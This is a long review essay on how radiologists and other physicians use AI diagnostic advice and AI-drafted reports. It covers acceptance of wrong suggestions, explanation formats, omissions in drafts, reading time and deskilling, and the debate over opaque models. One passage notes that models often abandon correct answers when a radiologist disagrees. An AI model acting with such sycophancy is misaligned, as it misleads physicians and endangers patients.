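> 0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 5.0 points

Everyone saw some explanation, however, so the experiment can't show whether a box is better than none.

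The low accuracy with wrong advice is more worrying than the difference between the formats. One film showed a right-sided pneumothorax, and 153 of 158 physicians diagnosed it when the AI suggested it. When the AI suggested pneumonia in the lower right lung instead, only 15 of 57 did. These physicians had the film open in a proper viewer and could have looked for the edge of the lung. Many of them were not radiologists, and nobody read the film without advice, so the wrong advice may not have caused every miss. But it seems unlikely that three-quarters of them would have missed the pneumothorax on their own, given that nearly all physicians diagnosed it when the AI suggested it.

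### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a published series of teaching cases. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses, with no options to choose from and no time limit.

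The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4 with its mistakes left in. Of these three, one got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one got a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and one got a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

| Advice | Radiologists | Cases GPT-4 got right | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
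|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% (80% counting the whole list) | +2.5 points | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the list's first diagnosis.

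Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the 24 radiologists who worked without AI (95% confidence interval for the difference, 5.3 to 19.2 points). It also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7. The lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step arguments, so length can't explain the advantage. The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful.

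Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise its errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, whose first diagnosis radiologists usually followed even when it was wrong, but not when it is compared with the short answer. Radiologists given the short answer followed wrong advice about as often as those given the reasoning. The step-by-step group gained mainly by accepting more of the right advice, and by receiving more of it.

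Errors in the reasoning didn't make the radiologists less likely to accept a correct diagnosis either. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with a faulty step-by-step explanation, they accepted it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was sound. If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, they should have accepted it less often when the explanation was faulty. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis from the images and skimmed the text.

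Part of the 7.2-point difference may come from GPT-4's accuracy, because it got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a short answer. The extra correct case could account for up to 5 points. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct and still found an advantage for the reasoning, with the odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high. They then kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong (eight cases, judging from the percentages). On these, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

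Step-by-step reasoning may well meet the test for a useful explanation, since radiologists who saw it accepted more of the right advice and no clearly larger share of the wrong advice. But the evidence on wrong advice is thin, with only 92 answers to the four cases that GPT-4 got wrong. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. The radiologists saw only selected images, so they could not scroll through the whole scan for evidence against a diagnosis, as they would at work. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, so even those with the best support got some cases wrong by overruling it.

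### Who benefits and who is misled

The Seoul National University Hospital experiment seems to contradict this, since better rationales raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of 1.71. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that ten readers chose diagnoses from a list for 100 chest cases, first alone and then with one of two randomly assigned models. GPT-5, given a radiologist's description of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right in 27%. AuntMinnie attributes the difference to the descriptions, but the models differed too.

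The odds ratios are easier to judge as percentages. Suppose that readers reject 30% of right suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. A better rationale would cut the rejections of right suggestions to 25%, based on the study's odds ratio of 0.79, and raise the acceptances of wrong ones to 42%. If each changed decision gained or lost one correct diagnosis, the better rationale would help overall only when the AI was right in more than 72% of cases. GPT-5's arrangement would slightly exceed that threshold, and GPT-4o's would be far below it.

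Two of the Seoul cases illustrate both effects. In one, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura for a synovial sarcoma and gave a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the other, three of five readers first missed mucormycosis, a fungal infection, but all five chose it after reading the model's rationale.

Expertise lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). In the same example, that would reduce wrong acceptances from 30% to 19%. The researchers apparently scored the rationales the models wrote rather than randomly assigning good and bad ones. A model may write its best rationales for mistakes that are easy to make, such as confusing two similar tumours, and readers might have made some of those mistakes anyway. The evidence that persuasive text causes errors is therefore weaker than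 the odds ratio suggests.

Less experienced readers also have more to gain. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes an experiment in which 12 readers, ranging from neuroradiologists to neurology and neurosurgery residents without formal radiology training, interpreted 40 brain MRI scans. Each reader wrote down the findings and three possible diagnoses, then revised the diagnoses after seeing GPT-4.1's suggestions. Omnicuris summarises a similar study of chest imaging, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in May 2026, in which residents in particular became more accurate.

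GPT-4.1's advice was based on the readers' own descriptions of the scans. Three models, including GPT-4.1, were right 78.8% to 83.8% of the time when given the neuroradiologists' descriptions. With the radiology residents' descriptions, the least accurate model was right about 71% of the time. So the readers who most needed help got worse advice. The advice also isn't independent evidence about the patient, because it relies on the reader's description. If a resident describes a skin fold as the edge of a collapsed lung, the model has no image to check that against.

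Experts sometimes benefit too. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, specialists diagnosing cases from their own field did 13 points better with the AI's step-by-step reasoning than without AI. A neuroradiologist who writes a good description may already have worked out the diagnosis, but a specialist who sees one or two images and a few lines of text may still need a suggestion.

Individual radiologists also differ in how often they accept AI suggestions. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of the AI's suggestions for their reports. Those rates alone don't show who judged the suggestions best, because that depends on which suggestions were correct.

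### Why readers accept wrong answers

One proposed reason is that fluent, assured language makes a conclusion seem better founded than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says the studies it identified did not test it directly. The Seoul results fit the idea, but radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues were about as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when GPT-4 gave a short answer as when it gave a long argument. Both versions were presumably fluent. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give readers the same wrong diagnosis and facts in assured and in hesitant wording.

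In the Seoul study, readers were more likely to make good decisions when the model's stated confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82), though the association was weaker among experts. Stated confidence would mislead readers whose model is often confident when it is wrong, as several models were in The Decoder's account of the newer RadLE test.

Another explanation is anchoring, in which a reader who sees an answer first may judge everything else in relation to it. Radiologists followed the first item on the ranked list in 63% to 80% of the cases in which it was wrong, even though the list named alternatives, which should have counteracted anchoring. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so physicians stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on the list. They draw on older psychological research in which people who judged diagrams of possible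 faults became less sensitive to missing branches as more branches were listed. The experiment did not test this mechanism, and it would be useful to compare the five-item list with lists of two or ten diagnoses.

A confident answer may also lead readers to search less. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. They changed the category about as often because the AI had pointed out something they had missed as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. Residents may look at the image again when they change the category, but may simply feel reassured when they change only their confidence.

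The Johns Hopkins researchers similarly found that physicians who saw a box agreed with the AI more readily and after less thought than those who saw a typical film, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they did not rate the advice as significantly more useful, and they were no more confident in their diagnoses. Asking physicians whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to learn how it affects their judgement.

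### Ways to protect the reader's judgement

The simplest precaution is for physicians to read the image before they see the AI's answer. RT Medical recommends recording one's own hypothesis first, because confident readers in the Seoul study accepted fewer wrong suggestions. That is an inference, since confident readers may differ in many ways from readers told to write down an answer. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians had to open the film before the advice appeared, but about three-quarters of their diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong. They did not have to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so requiring that might work better.

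Physicians who read the image before seeing the AI's answer may also lose the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which suggestions improved general practitioners' accuracy when the doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect when they saw them afterwards. Advice that comes late is easier to reject, whether it is right or wrong. Whether the delay helps therefore depends on the AI's accuracy, as do the gain and loss from an explanation. Radiology studies need to compare the two orders directly and include wrong advice.

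If the physician records an answer first, the software should probably not pass it to the model, because models often change correct answers when the prompt includes a radiologist's disagreement. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* also found that misleading cues did more harm when they appeared to come from an authority.

In breast screening, where two radiologists often read each mammogram, a hospital can keep the readings separate. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists possible uses of AI, including as an independent second reader, to sort examinations by risk, and to advise a radiologist during the reading. An independent AI can't influence the radiologist's first reading, but whoever settles their disagreements will know what the AI concluded.

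Another approach is to give the physician evidence without an answer. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, a program retrieved reference text for 104 radiology questions. A radiologist with seven years of experience answered 51% correctly unaided and 68% with the text. This was one person answering the same questions twice, so some of the gain may have come from practice. *AI co-pilot* reports a larger test, in which residents used a tool that finds similar chest CT cases. The residents could name up to three diagnoses for each of 50 patients with rare lung diseases. On average, they included the right one for 9.2 patients without the tool and 16.8 with it.

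Physicians who receive only reference text or similar cases have no AI diagnosis to adopt, though poorly chosen material could still mislead them. They also have to do more of the work themselves, whereas developers market drafting software as a way to save work.

None of these experiments tested showing physicians the evidence against the AI's answer. The ranked list came closest, and its failure suggests that naming alternatives is not enough. For the emergency patient's pneumothorax, listing "skin fold" second would give the radiologist little to check. A note that lung markings seem to continue beyond the line would give the radiologist a specific sign to look for on the film that counts against the AI's first answer.

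### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in who took part, how often the AI was wrong and what the researchers compared:

| Task | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Readings without AI | Same advice with and without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram rating | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | No | No |
| Aneurysm detection | 9 readers | 10 of 20 | Yes | No |
| Cause of breathing failure | 457 clinicians | 3 of 6 | Yes | Yes |
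| Chest film with a box or a typical film | 220 physicians | 2 of 8 | No | No |
| CT or MRI case with a written explanation | 101 radiologists | 4 to 7 of 20 | Yes | No |
| Chest case with a rationale | 10 readers | 24% or 73% | Yes | No |

The experiments differ most in how often physicians followed wrong advice. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians given wrong advice made the wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time, whereas radiologists adopted GPT-4's wrong short answers less than a third of the time. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the first figure includes every wrong diagnosis and the second includes only those that matched GPT-4's wrong answer. Expertise probably explains some of the rest, since most of the Johns Hopkins physicians were trainees.

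How the researchers presented the advice may matter as much. They told the Johns Hopkins physicians that the AI performed about as well as experts, and let them accept its diagnosis without typing anything. Dratsch and colleagues gave readers ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one. The radiologists who used GPT-4 had to type a diagnosis themselves, which may have prompted some of them to reconsider. A hospital whose software has a one-click "accept" button would be closer to the Johns Hopkins conditions.

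The mix of cases affects how much AI advice can help or harm physicians' accuracy. Nearly all physicians read an easy film correctly without help, so good advice adds little, while bad advice can cause many errors. The reverse is true for a rare disease, which most readers get wrong at first. Several of the experiments used teaching cases, which tend to be harder than a hospital's usual films, so the results may overstate how much AI advice would help in ordinary practice.

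The laboratory setting could bias the results in either direction. Participants may be less careful than usual because they know their mistakes won't harm a patient, or more careful because they know they are being tested. The AI in these experiments was also wrong in at least a fifth of cases. A radiologist whose software was wrong in one case out of fifty might go days without seeing an error and stop looking for one.

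In the experiments in the table, physicians received a diagnosis, a rating or a marked spot, so they always knew which conclusion to question. None of them had to correct a whole report. A radiologist who does so also has to notice missing findings, such as the rib fracture that the four-sentence draft doesn't mention.

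## The time it takes to check a draft and the findings it leaves out

Suppose the emergency patient's draft reports the pneumothorax but leaves out a left rib fracture. A radiologist can check the pneumothorax by looking at the top of the right lung. Nothing in the draft directs them to the left ribs, so they will find the fracture only by tracing every rib, as they would without a draft.

### False statements and omissions

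If a draft wrongly reports a fracture in a healthy rib, the radiologist can look at that rib and delete the sentence within seconds. An omitted finding could be anywhere on the film, so checking for one takes as long as a full reading, even if the draft turns out to be complete. A false "There is no consolidation" takes longer to check than the rib but less time than an omission, because the radiologist knows what to look for but not where.

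Explaining the draft's four sentences doesn't help a physician find the broken rib, because boxes and written reasoning cover only the findings that the draft mentions. Repeated drafts reveal the fracture only if at least one mentions it, and an agent's trace reveals it only if the agent ran a tool that detects fractures. A draft could therefore come with an explanation for every sentence, as the AMA wants, and still leave out the broken rib.

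The same problem occurs outside radiology. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from spoken consultations, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. A physician checking such a note took part in the consultation and may remember what the patient said, whereas a radiologist checking a draft report has no such memory to rely on and has to read the scan.

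Readers may also search less when the software reports nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. They also spent less time looking at the cancers. They handled false alarms much better, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

### Errors in unedited drafts

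AI drafts of chest X-ray reports have improved considerably. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) found at least one clinically significant error in 19.9% of the reports by the model Flamingo-CXR. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate for MAIRA-X, a successor to MAIRA-2 that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on 3.1 million of the clinic's chest studies. Nine radiologists, three per report, reviewed original and AI-written reports for 600 patients without knowing which were which.

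| Reports with at least one | Radiologists' originals | MAIRA-X drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Error in a sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Error of any kind | 15.4% | 20.6% |

The drafts' statements were nearly as good as the originals', but the drafts left out findings more often. The gap was 1.3 percentage points for errors in a sentence and 4.7 points for omissions. The model's main weakness was therefore omissions, which are harder for a radiologist to catch.

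The reviewers often disagreed. For 80% of the corrections to MAIRA-X's drafts, only one of the three reviewers had flagged the problem. In one case, a reviewer marked the stated position of a catheter tip as a critical error, another added that a corner of the lung was outside the picture, and the third accepted the draft unchanged. Suppose that every correction was justified and that each reviewer independently caught a share c of the errors. Among the errors that anyone caught, the share that only one reviewer caught would be

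> 3c(1 − c)² / (1 − (1 − c)³)

This equals 80% when c is about 19%. The reviewers probably caught a larger share of the serious errors, because many corrections were minor or debatable. But the low agreement is a reason to doubt that one physician's check finds nearly everything.

The three most senior radiologists then reviewed every case flagged as critical and kept only the errors that at least two of the three confirmed. This lowered the rate of critical errors to 3.1% for the drafts and 1.2% for the originals. The review could not have raised the rates, because nobody rechecked the unflagged cases.

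MedVersa was one of the drafting models in the RadFlag test, and *NEJM AI* published an evaluation of it in 2026. In an earlier preprint, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2024) report that radiologists found MedVersa's drafts as good as or better than human reports in 71% of cases, so the human report was better in the other 29%. They also report that using the model reduced writing time and discrepancies. In the RadFlag test, GPT-4 judged 37% of MedVersa's sentences false. Both results could be right, because a radiologist comparing whole reports can disregard a trivial mismatch that GPT-4 counts as an error.

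### Radiologists working from drafts

The largest of the studies in routine care comes from Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) compared 11,980 X-ray exams that radiologists reported from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using drafts. The average time per exam fell by 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%, with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the drop. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025) mentions gains of up to 40% for some radiologists and up to 80% in unpublished later work.

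Colleagues who didn't know which reports had started as drafts rated 800 of the signed reports and found no difference in clinical accuracy or omissions. Radiologists later corrected 16 reports written without drafts and 17 written with them. These results are reassuring, but neither measure is very sensitive. The raters agreed unanimously on only 61.4% of the reports, and a correction requires someone to notice the error. About 0.1% of the Northwestern reports were corrected, whereas reviewers found critical errors in 3.0% of the Mayo Clinic's original reports. The Northwestern radiologists could also choose whether to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for simpler films.

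Huang and colleagues also tested a program that searched the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces needing prompt attention. The program ran in the background without alerting anyone, and it flagged 24 of the 33 cases serious enough for the radiologist to notify the clinical team. The drafts for the other nine stated that there was no significant pneumothorax, and the radiologists had described eight of those nine pneumothoraces as small, suspected or uncertain. A draft like these could leave out the emergency patient's small pneumothorax. But drafts can also include findings that a physician has missed. One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax that the program had identified.

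Hong and colleagues published a smaller study of chest X-rays in *Radiology* in 2025. According to HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time*, they compared sessions with and without AI drafts, and two experienced thoracic radiologists rated the reports. The researchers also checked factual accuracy on 258 films. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that sensitivity improved for several findings. For example, it rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for widening of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. The review adds that the study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

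In a prospective study from 2026, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists independently reported each patient's images, one with an AI draft and one without. This design prevents radiologists from using drafts only for easier films. The reports that began as drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12) and for agreement (4.30 against 4.14). A senior radiologist revised all the reports before the hospital used them, so the scores don't show how safe it would be for the junior radiologists to sign them on their own.

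In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), Acosta, Dogra and colleagues planted one to three errors in half of their simulated drafts for 20 chest CT scans. Three readers edited either a draft or a standard normal template. An independent radiologist found about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 signed reports that began as drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates, a difference that could be due to chance. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not, but could not highlight findings the draft omitted. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI.

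| Study | Scans | Time without a draft | Time with a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | X-rays of all body parts | 189.2 s | 159.8 s |
| Hong and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 34.2 s | 19.8 s |
| *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* | Chest X-rays | 114.3 s | 105.4 s |
| Acosta and colleagues | Chest CT | 573 s | 435 s |

The saving in the third study could be due to chance, and one of its three radiologists was about 9% slower with AI. Radiologists in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reported a larger saving, taking 13 minutes per CT scan with AI and 26 without it. They also reported missing nothing in their own review, but they couldn't report a finding they never noticed. The paper calls for a separate evaluation of accuracy and safety.

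### How many errors reach the signed report

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 drafts contain an important error and that the physician catches 60% of these errors. The number of signed reports with an error is

> 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 20

The total changes in proportion to the share of drafts with an error and to the share of errors that the physician misses:

| Drafts with an important error | Physician catches 40% | Physician catches 60% | Physician catches 80% |
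|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 40 |

A better model helps only if physicians keep checking its drafts. If just 2% of 1,000 drafts contained an error but physicians signed every draft without reading it, 20 errors would again reach the signed reports.

An average catch rate also does not show whether the missed errors are false statements or omissions. Suppose half of the 50 errors are false statements, of which the physician catches 80%, and half are omissions, of which the physician catches 40%. The physician still misses 20 errors, but 15 of them are omissions.

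Whether 20 is acceptable depends on how many errors the same physicians would make without drafts. By the reviewers' initial count at the Mayo Clinic, 1,000 drafts would include 46 with a critical error, and 1,000 original reports would include 30. If editing introduced no new errors, radiologists would have to catch 16 of the 46, or 35%, to match the original reports. By the senior radiologists' stricter count, the figures are 31 and 12, so radiologists editing the drafts would have to catch 19 of the 31, or 61%. If they caught 60%, the edited drafts would have clearly fewer critical errors than the original reports by the first count and about as many by the second.

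None of the studies of radiologists working from drafts reports this catch rate. Raters in Huang and colleagues' study assessed the signed reports but not the drafts behind them, while those in Sharma and colleagues' study assessed unedited drafts. Acosta and colleagues planted errors, but they report the total number of errors in the signed reports, not how many of the planted errors remained.

Studies of related tasks have measured how many errors reviewers catch. Radiology Business describes an experiment where six radiologists searched 200 reports for 150 planted errors and caught roughly 80% to 89%, depending on their experience. They knew they were looking for errors, and some errors, such as misspellings, were visible without the scan. Outside radiology, *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from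 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. Radiologists may well catch a smaller share of the errors in a draft, because they have to check the image to find many of them.

### Less checking or less dictation

A thorough check for omissions requires a full reading of the images, so a large time saving could mean that physicians are skipping part of that reading. But a draft also reduces dictation and typing, which could save time without affecting the reading. Most studies measure only the total time for reading and reporting.

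A drop in total reporting time shows that a radiologist spent less time reading the film only if the drop is larger than the time normally spent dictating. If a radiologist normally spends 30 seconds reading a film and 40 seconds dictating, a perfect draft could cut the total from 70 seconds to 30 by removing the need to dictate. A fall to 20 seconds would mean that the radiologist had also spent less time reading.

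The clearest evidence of shorter reading times comes from software that gave radiologists abnormality scores instead of a draft. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists interpreted 18,680 chest films over four months, with AI results available during two of those months. When the AI detected no abnormality, the average reading time was 10.8 seconds with its results and 13.1 seconds without. When it detected one, the time hardly changed (18.6 seconds with its results and 18.4 without). Less dictation is unlikely to explain this pattern, so the radiologists probably searched less or decided sooner on the films where the AI detected nothing. The difference is only about two seconds, but those are the films on which the AI could have missed a finding.

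*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Liew et al., 2026) found a much larger drop at a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest films without AI, then reported the same films at least four weeks later using a template filled in with a classifier's findings. For films the classifier labelled normal, the median time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. This is consistent with both explanations, because a normal template needs the least editing and a normal result gives the least reason to search. Taking 12 seconds is not necessarily careless, since the radiologists in the previous study spent about as long when they worked without AI on films in which the AI had detected nothing.

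The Singapore radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases and added one in only 3.1%. The classifier may have often given false alarms and rarely missed anything, or the radiologists may have checked what it showed more carefully than what it left out. Liew and colleagues did not assess accuracy, so either explanation is possible. Rib fractures are not among the classifier's ten target findings, so a film whose only abnormality was a broken rib could be classed as normal, and the radiologist would have to notice the fracture and type it in.

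Eye tracking can separate the two kinds of time. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) recorded where eight residents and medical students looked as they reported 35 bedside chest films in three ways. They typed a report, filled in a template in a later session, and finally corrected a template that an AI model had filled in.

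| Seconds per film | Typed report | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced residents, total time | 62.2 | 23.6 | 18.8 |
| Experienced residents, looking at the film | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Novices, total time | 114.0 | 51.0 | 31.1 |
| Novices, looking at the film | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |

The AI-filled template saved the experienced residents 43 seconds compared with typing, but less than 2 of those seconds came from spending less time looking at the film. This strongly supports the dictation explanation. Most of the saving came from the template without any AI. The novices saved 83 seconds, almost 20 of them from spending less time looking at the film. The AI may not have caused that reduction, because the difference in gaze between the empty and AI-filled templates was not statistically significant. The readers also used the three methods in the same order on the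 same films, so practice may have helped.

The novices' agreement with a panel of experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.54 with typed reports to 0.71 with the AI-filled template. The AI alone scored 0.81. Novices could therefore look at the images less and still do better by accepting the AI's suggestions, so their average accuracy doesn't show whether they could catch its mistakes. Readers using either template tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the lungs and heart, which the template didn't cover. The emergency patient's pneumothorax and broken rib are both in those areas.

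A better experiment would add a condition in which radiologists read the film without a draft, record their findings, and let software turn these into prose. This would remove most of the dictation without reducing the reading. If radiologists were faster still when they saw a draft from the start, it would probably be because they spent less time reading the film. Researchers could plant equal numbers of false statements and omissions in the drafts and report how often radiologists catch each kind. They could also track which parts of a film the radiologist looks at, or how long each CT slice stays on the screen.

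Researchers need a better reference than the signed report to count the findings that both the draft and the radiologist missed. Lim and colleagues compared reports for emergency patients who had a chest film and a CT scan on the same day. A hospital could review both images from such patients for rib fractures and nodules that are visible on CT and, in hindsight, on the film.

### Whether radiologists keep the skill to check

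If regular use of drafts made radiologists worse at reading films unaided, they would catch fewer of the findings a draft leaves out, and more errors would reach the signed reports even if the drafts stayed as good as before. The reporting studies do not test this, because they compare work with and without AI rather than unaided reading before and after long use. The evidence from clinical notes comes from outside radiology and measures how well people correct a text, not whether they lose skill over time.

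The concern is greatest for trainees. The novices in the eye-tracking study had reported an average of only 75 chest films, and they looked at each film for about a third as long with the AI-filled template as when they typed their own report. Trainees who always worked that way might get less practice at searching a film, although correct suggestions could also teach them what to look for. Junior radiologists who used drafts scored higher, but their scores reflect the draft and the radiologist together, so they don't show how drafts affect the radiologist's own skill.

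A hospital could test for lost skill by having its radiologists read a set of films without drafts before it introduces the software and at regular intervals afterwards. The films should include subtle findings that drafts often omit. A control group that kept working without drafts would help separate any effect of the software from changes due to experience.

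## Relying on test results instead of explanations: the argument, regulation and liability

A radiologist can check a program's finding of a collapsed lung by looking for the lung's edge, but nobody can check by eye its prediction that a heart is pumping weakly. A physician could still have good reason to rely on that prediction if the program had done well in tests on similar patients. Some philosophers and physicians argue that such tests matter more than explanations, which medicine can do without. Regulators then have to decide how much testing is enough, and courts have to decide who pays when a tested program is wrong.

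### The argument from treatments that nobody understands

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Physicians may use a treatment that trials have shown to be safe and effective, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. Researchers can test a diagnostic program in much the same way, by comparing its outputs with what patients turn out to have.
3. An explanation of a single output adds little to those tests, because it doesn't reliably show whether the output is correct.
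4. Physicians may therefore rely on an opaque program for the uses in which it has performed well.

The philosopher Alex John London defended the comparison with treatments in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), citing aspirin and lithium much as the AMA's council later cited acetaminophen. London also warned that a convincing theory can mislead. In a standard example from the 1980s, physicians gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, on the sensible theory that these heartbeats can be fatal. A trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

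In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that physicians should not rely on current explanations for reassurance about individual patients. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but the physician has to guess which feature there the model used, and people tend to guess that it was the one they would have looked for. The paper recommends thorough testing instead, though it accepts that explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

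Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why good test results could justify believing an output. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can follow it. Evidence that a program is reliable includes validation, tests of whether small changes disrupt its results, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that a physician who is justified in believing an output must still decide whether acting on it is right for the patient.

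The premise about explanations is the easiest to dispute in radiology. It is well supported for heat maps, which were worse than the classifier's own score at identifying false alarms in Hanoi. It is much weaker for a box around a pneumothorax, because the box shows the radiologist where to find evidence that can confirm or rule out the finding. The argument is strongest for the weak heart, where physicians have no such evidence to examine.

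### Averages, drift and reasons for the patient

A program can be accurate on average but do badly for one group of patients. Suppose a program misreads 10 of 1,000 films of standing patients and 50 of 200 films taken at the bedside. It is right on 95% of all films but only 75% of the bedside ones, so a physician in intensive care who knew only the first figure would trust it too much.

Defenders of testing can reply that developers should report results for each group of patients. That works for groups someone has thought of, but a developer who hadn't noticed that a program relied on chest drains would have no reason to report separate results for patients without them, though a heat map might reveal the problem.

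Drugs also work only on average, but a physician can often see whether a fever falls and change the prescription if it doesn't, whereas a missed cancer may give no sign for a year.

The comparison with drugs also depends on physicians using the same product that researchers tested. A drug's active ingredient stays the same, but a vendor can replace an AI model overnight. Even if the software stays the same, its performance can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

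In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Bjerring and Busch (2021) raise a different objection. They argue that patients have a right to take part in decisions about their care, and that a physician who can't explain why a program reached its conclusion can't give them the information they need to do so. The physician can at least tell the patient how often the program is right, which is roughly what patients learn about many laboratory tests. The objection has little force for a visible nodule, because the radiologist can show the patient the nodule regardless of why the model reported it.

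Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants developers to build models whose workings people can follow from the start, rather than opaque models with or without explanations added afterwards. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019) points out that an added explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use it instead of the model. For tables of data, such as ages and test results, Rudin argues that simple models often do as well as opaque ones. Her example is a set of three short rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used.

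Images are harder, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a new image with stored examples and add up the similarities. Barnett and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to breast masses on mammograms. A radiologist can see which stored mass the network matched to the new one, but not why it rated the two as similar. Showing examples may not protect readers from wrong advice. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians who saw a typical film of the suggested disease were wrong about three-quarters of the time when the advice was wrong. However, those films illustrated the advice of a simulated AI and were not part of a model's calculation.

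Rudin's proposal also has no established equivalent for models that write whole reports. Hospitals using such drafting software currently have to rely on test results, imperfect explanations, the radiologist's own reading, or a combination of these.

### Which claims a trial can support

Trials work best for a narrow question with a fixed set of answers. The FDA authorised the retinal program IDx-DR in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Its developer had tested it on about 900 primary care patients and compared its results with specialists' gradings of separate photographs. Sensitivity was about 87% and specificity about 90%. The program can only reject a poor image or give one of two answers, so the trial covered almost everything it could do.

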